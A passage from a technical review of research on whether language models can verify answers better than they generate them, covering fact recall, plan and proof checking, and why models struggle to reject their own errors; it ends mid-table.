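A small study of newer models shows how the choice of measure affects the conclusion. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a workshop abstract, Jain (2026) tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 54.7% of the problems at least once. When it chose among its own samples, it was right on 41.9%. Jain describes this as recovering 36% of the model's "sampling headroom" and calls the difference a cliff.

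The abstract gives neither a definition of headroom nor the accuracy of a single sample. If headroom means coverage minus single-sample accuracy, one can work out the missing number. Writing s for single-sample accuracy,

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36,

which gives s ≈ 34.7%. If Jain measured headroom from another baseline, such as the majority vote, then 34.7% is the accuracy of that baseline instead.

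With the first definition, the same data give three quite different impressions:

| Derived from Jain's figures | Value |
|---|---|
| Choice gain over a single sample | about 7 points |
| Selection shortfall from coverage | about 13 points |
| Correct choice when a correct sample exists | about 77% |

A title about a cliff emphasises the 13-point shortfall, but a model's own judgment alone also raised its accuracy from about 35% to 42%. The gain is what matters when deciding whether to add a self-check, and the shortfall matters when deciding whether to look for a better verifier.

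The percentages correspond to 47 problems with at least one correct sample and 36 correct choices, compared with about 30 expected from choosing a sample at random. The difference of about six problems, or 7 points, is suggestive, but the standard error of an accuracy near 42% on 86 problems is about 5 points. A paired comparison of the two methods on the same problems is more precise, and how much more depends on how the eight samples for each problem split between right and wrong.

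Jain also reports that the cliff widens with capability, based on the stronger generator's larger shortfall. Two model families are weak evidence of a trend. A larger shortfall also need not mean worse judgment, since a model with more headroom can recover a larger share of it and still fall more points short.

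## Recognising and recalling facts

The clearest evidence that a model judges answers better than it produces them comes from questions about single facts. Most of it is from experiments in which Davidson and colleagues taught models newly created facts.

### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so they cannot tell whether a model needs more exposure to produce a fact than to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by using 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One such fact is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on these sentences, one smaller (3 to 4 billion parameters) and one larger (11 to 14 billion) from each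 of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

After each pass through the training sentences (an epoch), the researchers tested whether a model could name the cure, whether it accepted Hoibalbali as the cure, and whether it rejected a wrong pairing. The training text contained only statements, so the models had never practised any of these tasks on the invented facts. To offset the models' tendency to agree, the researchers asked for each verdict both as "is the answer correct?" and as "is the answer incorrect?".

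All eight models learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could verify facts with accuracy well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but in the smaller Phi-4 model it never closed during training. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, fell smoothly, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

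Verification also survived later training better than recall did. The researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stabilised at a much higher level. Larger models kept more of the ability to verify, as did models trained for longer on the invented facts before the switch.

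In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer, then continued training. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge the old answer, they still accepted it along with the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that nothing in the new sentences indicates that the old answer is wrong, which is also true of most real updates a model receives.

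This failure may matter less for self-verification, because a model that no longer produces the old answer seldom has to judge it. The main risk is that a user proposes an outdated answer and the model confirms it. But the result suggests that the model's verdicts may rest on how often it has seen two names together, since a verifier that accepted any frequent pairing would behave in the same way. Such a verifier would also do well on the earlier tests, because the wrong pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe join an invented answer to a real question. A model can reject the pairing of Hoibalbali with malaria, for example, from what it already knows about malaria. They chose such pairings because whether a made-up drug cures a different made-up disease has no clear answer, but this choice makes the wrong pairings easier to reject than confusable alternatives would be.

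### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues summarise these results as three regimes of exposure to a fact. With too little exposure, a model can neither produce nor verify the fact. With more, it can verify the fact but not produce it. With still more, it can do both.

To see whether deployed models follow the same pattern, they used real facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. Closing prices of the S&P 500, an American share index, get the most coverage, scores of NBA basketball games get less, and the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery get very little. For the wrong candidates, they changed true values by at most 2% for a price, 1 to 10 points for a basketball score, and up to 20 for each of two lottery numbers.

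OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models passed through the regimes in the expected order. For older events they could often do neither task, or only verify, while for recent ones they could usually do both. The change came earliest for share prices. For lottery numbers, the models never fully reached the third regime in any year. Topic and date only approximate exposure, because nobody outside the companies can count how often each fact appeared in training.

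Part of the gap here may also come from how precise the answers have to be. A model that roughly remembers a game may find a proposed score plausible, or notice that one team's total is too high, without being able to give both totals exactly. This advantage for verification shrinks as the wrong answer gets closer to the correct one.

Some verdicts on the lottery numbers were based on assumptions about the prompt rather than on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers in one case after reasoning that statements in such prompts usually match the data they come from, and rejected them in another after reasoning that such specific numbers were probably a test for made-up answers.

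The researchers also tested whether models accept outdated facts, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song held a certain rank in a given week, when it had actually held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. Models rejected these songs less often than songs picked at random from the top ten. With the year and the distance in weeks held fixed, the odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT-5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. This is weaker evidence of the multi-verse state than it first appears, because only songs from earlier weeks are outdated answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted songs from later weeks about as often, which looks more like mixing up neighbouring dates. GPT-5.4 did make more mistakes with songs from earlier weeks than with songs from later ones.

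### Settling a dispute about a score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the gap with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013. Alice is right. For games from this period, GPT-5.4 gives the correct score 50% of the time when asked directly. It accepts a true score 80% of the time and rejects a false one 88% of the time. If the model judges each proposal separately, there are four possible outcomes, and their probabilities follow by multiplication:

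| | Rejects Bob's score (0.88) | Accepts Bob's score (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's score (0.80)** | Alice wins: 70.4% | Both accepted: 9.6% |
| **Rejects Alice's score (0.20)** | Neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

The multiplication assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which they may not be, since a model that recalls the game well is likely to get both right. But the model accepts Alice's score 80% of the time and Bob's 12% of the time, so Alice wins more often than Bob by 68 percentage points whether or not the verdicts are independent. If a coin flip settles the cases where the model accepts both scores or neither, Alice wins 84% of the time.

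Davidson and colleagues compare the 70% with the 50% for recall and describe asking for the score directly as a coin flip. This understates how well recall works, because a random guess at a basketball score is almost never right. When the model recalls the wrong score, it will usually match neither Alice's nor Bob's, and one can then flip a coin to choose the winner. With this rule, Alice wins about 75% of the time using recall. Verification is still better, but by about 9 points instead of 20.

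### More reasoning and smaller models

The researchers then raised the models' reasoning effort from low to medium. The table shows averages over the three kinds of data, with low effort first. It lists the models in each family from largest to smallest.

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts the true answer | Rejects a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
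| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

More effort did not help any of the models produce answers. The OpenAI models accepted more candidates, both true and false, so an acceptance was about as informative as before. For GPT-5.4 mini, an acceptance multiplied the odds that a candidate was true by about 1.5 at low effort and 1.6 at medium effort. Its rejections became more informative because it rejected only 9% of true candidates at medium effort, down from 29% at low effort.

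The smaller models in each family are distilled, meaning they learned partly by imitating a larger one. Davidson and colleagues report that distillation widens the gap between verifying and producing. The raw gap is wider for the distilled models, but a raw gap can mean very little. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap at low effort, 39 points, because it produces no correct answers and gets 39% of its verdicts right, which is worse than it would do by always giving the same verdict. It produces no correct answers partly because it often declines to answer such questions. None of the models declined to give a verdict, so a model that has learned to say it doesn't know an answer may still confirm or deny one with no basis.

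### Whose wrong answers?

The most important limit of this work for self-verification is that the experimenters, rather than the model, supplied the incorrect candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues define a version of their measure that uses the model's own answers as candidates, but they focus on answers that users propose and leave best-of-N selection to future work.

If GPT-5.4 judged its own scores for the 2013 games as well as it judged the altered ones, it would accept 80% of its correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones. Half of its answers are correct, so about 87% of those it accepted would be right. If it still accepted 80% of its correct answers but also accepted 60% of its wrong ones, because whatever led it to produce them also made them look right, only 57% of the accepted answers would be correct. We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to the truth.

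When Song and colleagues filtered 21 base models' own answers to Natural Questions, no model's accuracy improved by a worthwhile amount. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.8. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these models had reached the third regime, in which both abilities have converged. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models answered only 6% to 46% of the questions correctly, so they could not reliably produce the answer for most of the facts.

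A mixture of the first and third regimes would explain the result better, because filtering can't help much when a model's answers to each question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The models may also have been poor at rejecting their own mistakes, which the tests with supplied candidates don't rule out. In either case the two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can be good at judging other people's proposals and gain nothing from judging its own.

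The second regime is also less useful for self-verification than it sounds. If a model can recognise an answer but never produces it, the model can confirm the answer for a user who already has it, but a program that draws candidates from the model will never have that answer to check. Self-verification needs facts that the model produces some of the time but recognises more reliably.

### Answers a model recognises but never gives

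*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise the correct answer among their own wrong ones. It used three small instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a vehicle. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up.

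Their measure of how well a model knows a fact is close to an AUROC within a single question, so it depends on how the answers are scored. The researchers scored answers by their likelihood, with and without a correction for length, by P(True), and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it processes the question and an answer. They trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions. They say that the model has hidden knowledge when the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

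P(True) ranked answers better than likelihood did for every model and kind of question. Likelihood is a weak baseline, but the result supports the recognition assumption in a setting close to self-verification, since the wrong answers were the model's own. The probe ranked answers better than P(True) in all 12 comparisons, by 40% on average. Its advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose P(True) already captured much of what the probe could detect.

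One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Its P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. It would have been hard to find the right answer with a self-check, even though the model contained the information needed.

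For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The table shows how often each way of choosing a final answer was right, averaged over the three models.

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
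|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| The most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe scores more than 10 points higher than picking a sample at random, but majority voting achieves most of that gain without a verifier. The probe adds less than 2 points over majority voting, and it requires 1,000 samples and a set of labelled training questions. It would gain another 8 points if the model produced the answers that the probe can recognise. For an even larger group of questions, the samples include a correct answer but the probe fails to pick it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of those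 answers without knowing them, in which case no verifier based on the model's own knowledge could identify them.

### Recall in newer models

These models were small, and newer ones store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the original article up to the point where the fact appears, could supply it by continuing the text or answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They counted a fact as known only if the model also answered four plain questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Without reasoning first, the two models failed that test for between a quarter and a third of the facts.

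Recall depended heavily on the direction of the question. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when it ran the other way. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four.

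So a model can often pick out an answer that it fails to produce, even at the scale of GPT-5. But Calderon and colleagues had the models choose between the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, which is easier than judging a single answer. As in the dispute between Alice and Bob, the models were also given the right answer and didn't have to come up with it themselves.

Reasoning can help models recall some of these answers. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found large gains from switching reasoning on in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. With up to 100 answers drawn per question, coverage was higher with reasoning in every case, and it nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B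 on one set of questions.

These results may differ from the flat ones in the table of reasoning effort because Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort, while the other two studies compared reasoning with none. Much of the benefit of reasoning may come early. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler worsened results on the first test.

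The rest of the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, in which the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. This could plausibly help a model recall the name of a band, but there may be no related facts that would help it recall a set of lottery numbers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concludes that by default they do not do their best reasoning when recalling facts.

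Better recall helps self-verification by putting more correct answers among the candidates, but it also leaves fewer errors for verification to catch. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, since reasoning that contained a false intermediate fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues showed that choosing answers whose reasoning contained no false facts would improve accuracy, but they identified the false facts with an external checker, a model that could search the web.

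## Checking reasoning, plans and code

When a model has to work out an answer instead of recalling it, checking the answer may be easier than producing it. The second claim in the usual argument, that a model judges better than it produces, seems most plausible in these cases. How much easier the check is depends on what the verifier has to do.

### Substituting an answer and following a solution

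Checking a proposed solution to x³ + 2x = 33 by substitution is easier than finding one by algebra or guessing. Substituting x = 3 gives 27 + 6 = 33, so 3 is a solution, while x = 4 gives 72 and fails. This check doesn't use the generator's derivation, so a mistake in the generator's algebra can't affect it. But substitution doesn't rule out other solutions. If the question asks for every real solution, the verifier also has to show that 3 is the only one, which is true here because the left side always increases with x.

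In a word problem, a shop buys 40 lamps at £15 each, sells three quarters of them at £24 each, and sells the rest at half that price. The generator must calculate the shop's profit. The shop pays £600 and takes £720 for the first 30 lamps and £120 for the other ten, so it makes £240. If the generator reads "half that price" as half of £15, it counts £75 for the last ten lamps and answers £195.

A verifier given only the answer "£195" cannot check it by substitution, so the obvious check is to solve the problem again. If it is also given the working, it can check each line in turn until it reaches the £75. To find that this line is wrong, it has to reread the problem and redo the step. The later lines contain no further mistakes, since 720 + 75 − 600 is 195. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same difficulty in proofs, where one false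 intermediate claim can leave the rest of the argument locally valid and the error invisible on the surface.

A verifier that checks each step accepts a solution only if every step passes, so small error rates add up. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will accept a correct ten-step solution only about 60% of the time.

### Working backwards from the answer

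*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) tried to make checking a word problem more like substitution. Its method hides one of the numbers in the problem and has the model predict it from the candidate answer. In the lamp problem, the program could replace 40 with X, add the statement that the profit was £195, and ask for X. The shop makes an average of £6 per lamp, so a profit of £195 would mean 32.5 lamps rather than 40. A profit of £240 gives the correct number.

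Working backwards can catch slips in arithmetic, but not a misreading that the model repeats. If the model again takes "half that price" to mean half of £15, the average profit is £4.875 per lamp, and 195 / 4.875 = 40, so the check confirms the wrong answer.

In the full procedure, the model produces five candidate answers and rewrites each one, together with the question, as a statement. The program hides each number in the problem in turn, has the model solve for it ten times, and counts how often the result matches the original number. It selects the candidate with the most matches. Hiding every number matters because some can't be recovered from the answer. In one example, the question asks for a worker's weekend earnings, which can't be used to work out her Friday hours. For tasks without suitable numbers, the model judges whether all the statements are true together, which is similar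 to P(True).

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points on six arithmetic tests and 0.8 points on two non-arithmetic tests. On the arithmetic tests, hiding numbers generally worked better than asking a True/False question, which suggests that changing the task makes checking easier.

However, the 60.8% is for a single attempt. A majority vote reached 78.0% without verification, and using the backward check to choose between the two most common answers raised this to only 78.3%. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer did not benefit.

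Weng and colleagues also looked at the 601 GSM8K problems for which the candidates included the correct answer and at least one wrong one. The check picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice among the different answers, so the model could tell its candidates apart to some extent. But the model already got 53.4% of these problems right in one attempt without random sampling, so the check added only 5.5 points.

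### Self-critique against an external checker

Stechly and colleagues tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on graph colouring, Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, tasks for which a simple program can check any solution. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the actions and properties renamed so that common sense doesn't help.

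GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it accepted the solution, the program stopped. Otherwise the program added the criticism to a history of all earlier attempts and asked again, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an external checker judged the solutions, and the feedback was either a bare statement that the answer was wrong or a description of the first error. In a further set of runs, the program repeated the original prompt, with no history or feedback, until the external checker accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

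| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| External checker, "wrong, try again" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| External checker, first error described | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| External checker, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

In Game of 24, GPT-4 gained 33 points when the checker described the first error and 31 when it said only "wrong, try again". In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the shorter feedback did slightly better. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback makes very little difference, but their Blocksworld results don't fit this. There, GPT-4 gained 47 points when the checker described the first error and only 20 with "wrong, try again", and repeating the original prompt worked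 better than telling GPT-4 that its earlier plans were wrong.

Repeating a prompt until a perfect checker accepts an answer directly measures coverage, the share of problems for which the model generates at least one correct answer. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring within 15 tries for 40% of the graphs. With self-critique it solved only 2%, even though it could generate correct answers for many more.

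| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its acceptance carried practically no information. Its verdicts were still right 72.4% of the time, because most of the colourings were wrong. (For Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues give a verdict accuracy of 71.8%, but their error counts imply 82.4%.)

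These errors were more harmful because the program kept the latest attempt, so a correct colouring that GPT-4 rejected could be replaced by a worse one. If the program had fallen back on the first attempt, a verifier that rejected nearly everything would have done little harm.

The result for Game of 24 is harder to explain. With those error rates, the odds that an expression is correct rise by a factor of 7.6 when GPT-4 accepts it. Starting from 5% accuracy, about 29% of accepted expressions should be correct, yet the loop solved only 3% of the problems. The error rates seem to come from a separate test on solutions the researchers constructed, and GPT-4 may have been much worse at rejecting its own mistakes.

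GPT-4's criticisms may also have misled later attempts. In Game of 24 they often contained incorrect suggestions, and in graph colouring they referred to edges that did not exist. GPT-4 also sometimes checked an answer correctly but gave the wrong verdict. Given a set of correct expressions, it calculated that 81.6% equalled 24 but labelled only 79.1% of the set correct.

### Instructions for checking a plan

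More recent models can do much better on the same kind of task. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They included 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. In the checking prompt, they instructed the model to look up the conditions each action requires, verify that they hold, apply the action, and write down the resulting state. Logistics is a task about delivering packages with trucks and planes.

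| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

Taking the majority of five verdicts on each plan raised the result for 3–5 blocks to 89.3%, nearly as good as the result with the external checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained about 21 points from self-critique on these problems, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld.

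Most of the gain depended on the instructions. On problems with 3–7 blocks, self-critique raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5% with the full checking prompt. Removing the definition of the actions lowered accuracy to 74.4%, and removing the numbered checking procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. Also removing the instruction to verify each action, which left only a request for step-by-step reasoning, lowered it to 57.5%, hardly better than a single attempt. With this last prompt, the model also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.4 calls per problem instead of 6.1, which suggests that it was accepting plans it had not properly checked.

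This strongly supports the earlier point that an easy checking algorithm helps a model only if the model carries it out. It may also explain part of the difference from GPT-4's results, although the models and planning prompts differed too. Bohnet and colleagues found that most remaining errors were false acceptances and that false rejections were very rare, the reverse of GPT-4's pattern in graph colouring.

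### Finding the first wrong step

A plan comes with exact rules for each action, but in ordinary reasoning the verifier has to judge whether each step follows. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. The verifier had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorted part of a list correctly but dropped the word "hypochlorite" when it put the parts together.

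People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best model, located them correctly only 52.9% of the time. The models were much better at repairing a solution once someone told them where the mistake was, so finding errors was the weaker skill.

Asking about each step separately improved GPT-4's overall accuracy, but it made models less accurate on solutions with no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional verdict is another chance to mark a correct step as wrong, as in the ten-step calculation above.

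Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. They compare these models with GPT-4 using its results from a prompt that shows the whole solution at once, which was often not its best prompt. The table also includes the best result Tyen and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 with any prompt. In the Dyck languages task, the model has to close a sequence of brackets in the right order.

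| Task | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |

The improvement was large on most tasks but almost disappeared on shuffled objects. Training a model to reason also helped more on some tasks than others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found the first error in word sorting 50.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the instruction-tuned version, but the two versions did almost equally well on arithmetic and shuffled objects.

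These solutions came from a 2023 model working on simple tasks, and stronger models make subtler mistakes on harder tasks. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

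The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones, so always giving the same verdict scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 89.7% when judging whether each solution was entirely correct, but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the same tasks were 85.7% and 52.5%. A verifier can thus reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw, which is good enough for discarding the proof but a poor basis for repairing it.

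Weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Even when a verifier scores fairly high, most of the solutions it accepts can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared better at verifying than generating, since it scored 78.2% when judging whole solutions but wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. Together with another summary score that Pandit and colleagues report, the 78.2% implies that it accepted about 98% of correct solutions and 41% of wrong ones. If it judged its own solutions equally well, only about 12% of those it accepted would be correct, because it wrote so few correct ones.

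### Why verifiers accept flawed proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six newer models judge olympiad proofs that language models had written and experts had marked. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They conclude that the smaller models are at most about 10% behind in verification, whereas frontier models are much stronger at solving hard problems. This supports the idea that checking takes less ability than solving. But the gap is larger than it sounds, because giving the same verdict every time already scores 50%. Qwen3.5-35B scores 27 points above that baseline, and Gemini scores 38 above it. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 points more often on average than the frontier models.

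Naik and colleagues identified two common ways verifiers accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed argument and declares it valid. In other cases, it notices that a justification is missing, supplies one itself, and judges the proof as if it had included that justification. In one prompt, they make use of this second tendency by instructing the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

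Strict step-by-step checking worked less well on proofs than it had on plans. A prompt requiring it almost eliminated false acceptances, but it also made models reject many correct proofs and lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by up to 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model may miss how the wider structure of a proof resolves an apparent local problem. Proofs in ordinary language also leave out obvious steps, whereas a plan lists every action, so a strict verifier can object to something in almost any proof.

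A varied set of prompts can catch more errors than a single prompt. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, find errors in 140 flawed proofs. At least one of the 12 prompts found the right error in 137 of the proofs, while the strictest prompt alone found it in 108. Another model had identified the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its descriptions. The prompts were too strict for general use, rejecting up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers built another set and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. Evidently, a single general prompt had not brought out the model's full ability to check proofs.

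Language models remain unreliable at grading proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 models on expert-graded solutions to the 2025 United States olympiad and found that even the best had considerable room for improvement.

### When judging is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, challenges the second claim. It reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed local errors in solutions that were nearly correct. Giving them explicit criteria improved their verdicts.

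For questions with a single correct answer, a model can check a candidate answer by solving the problem again without looking at the candidate, then comparing the two answers. Verdicts reached this way are at least as accurate as the model's own solutions. If the model's verdicts are less accurate when it reads the candidate, reading it is probably making them worse, and a likely reason is that the model repeats flawed arguments. Filtering by these less accurate verdicts can still help, as long as the model accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

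Programs are harder to compare, because two correct programs may have little code in common. A verifier that doesn't run the code has to trace what it would do, and can make mistakes. A test suite avoids those mistakes by running the program, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to include.

Explicit criteria help, but frontier models still misapply them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on judging whether AI agents' work met each item on a list of requirements. The models sometimes treated partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes added demands that weren't on the list, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 20.6% on coding tasks, so hard requirements explain only a small part of the failures.

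Comparisons across tasks give more support to the recognition assumption. Lu and colleagues found that verification was easier, and improved accuracy more, on logical and mathematical problems than on questions of factual recall, as one would expect from the complexity argument. Zhou and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are generally also better at verifying them, although the strength of this relationship depends on how hard the problems are. But Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers, because these models gained very little from checking themselves.

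## Judging one's own mistakes and those of other models

The third claim in the usual argument is that a model can recognise its own wrong answers as reliably as arbitrary wrong answers. A verifier has a separate false acceptance rate for each of these two kinds of error, and self-verification depends only on the rate for the model's own errors.

### Why a model's own errors are hard to reject

In self-verification, most of the wrong answers a model checks are ones to which it assigned a high probability. The gap in knowledge that made Monroe a likely answer may also make Monroe look right when the model checks it.

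To make this exact, take one question and list its possible wrong answers. Let q be the probability that the generator gives to a wrong answer, and v the probability that the verifier accepts it. The false acceptance rate on arbitrary wrong answers, f_any, is the plain average of v over the list. The rate on the model's own wrong answers, f_own, weights each by q. It follows that

f_own − f_any = Cov(q, v) / E[q],

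where the covariance and the average E run over the list of wrong answers.

Suppose a model asked for the third US president answers Jefferson 60% of the time, Monroe 30%, Adams 6%, Washington 3% and Lincoln 1%. The verifier accepts Monroe 90% of the time, Adams 20%, Washington 10% and Lincoln never. Its false acceptance rate is 30% if the four wrong names are weighted equally, but 71% if they are weighted by how often the model produces them.

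The covariance need not be positive. For example, a verifier that correctly checks every edge of a coloured graph rejects a bad colouring regardless of the probability the generator assigned to it. The third claim is therefore most plausible where checking relies on something other than the knowledge that produced the error.

A model can have a good overall score as a judge and still have a high f_own, the share of its own wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose ten models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, and one of them judges all 1,000 answers. It accepts 90% of the correct answers, whichever model gave them. It also accepts 5% of the other models' wrong answers and 90% of its own wrong answers. Overall, it judges 88.6% of the answers correctly.

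| Answers from | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
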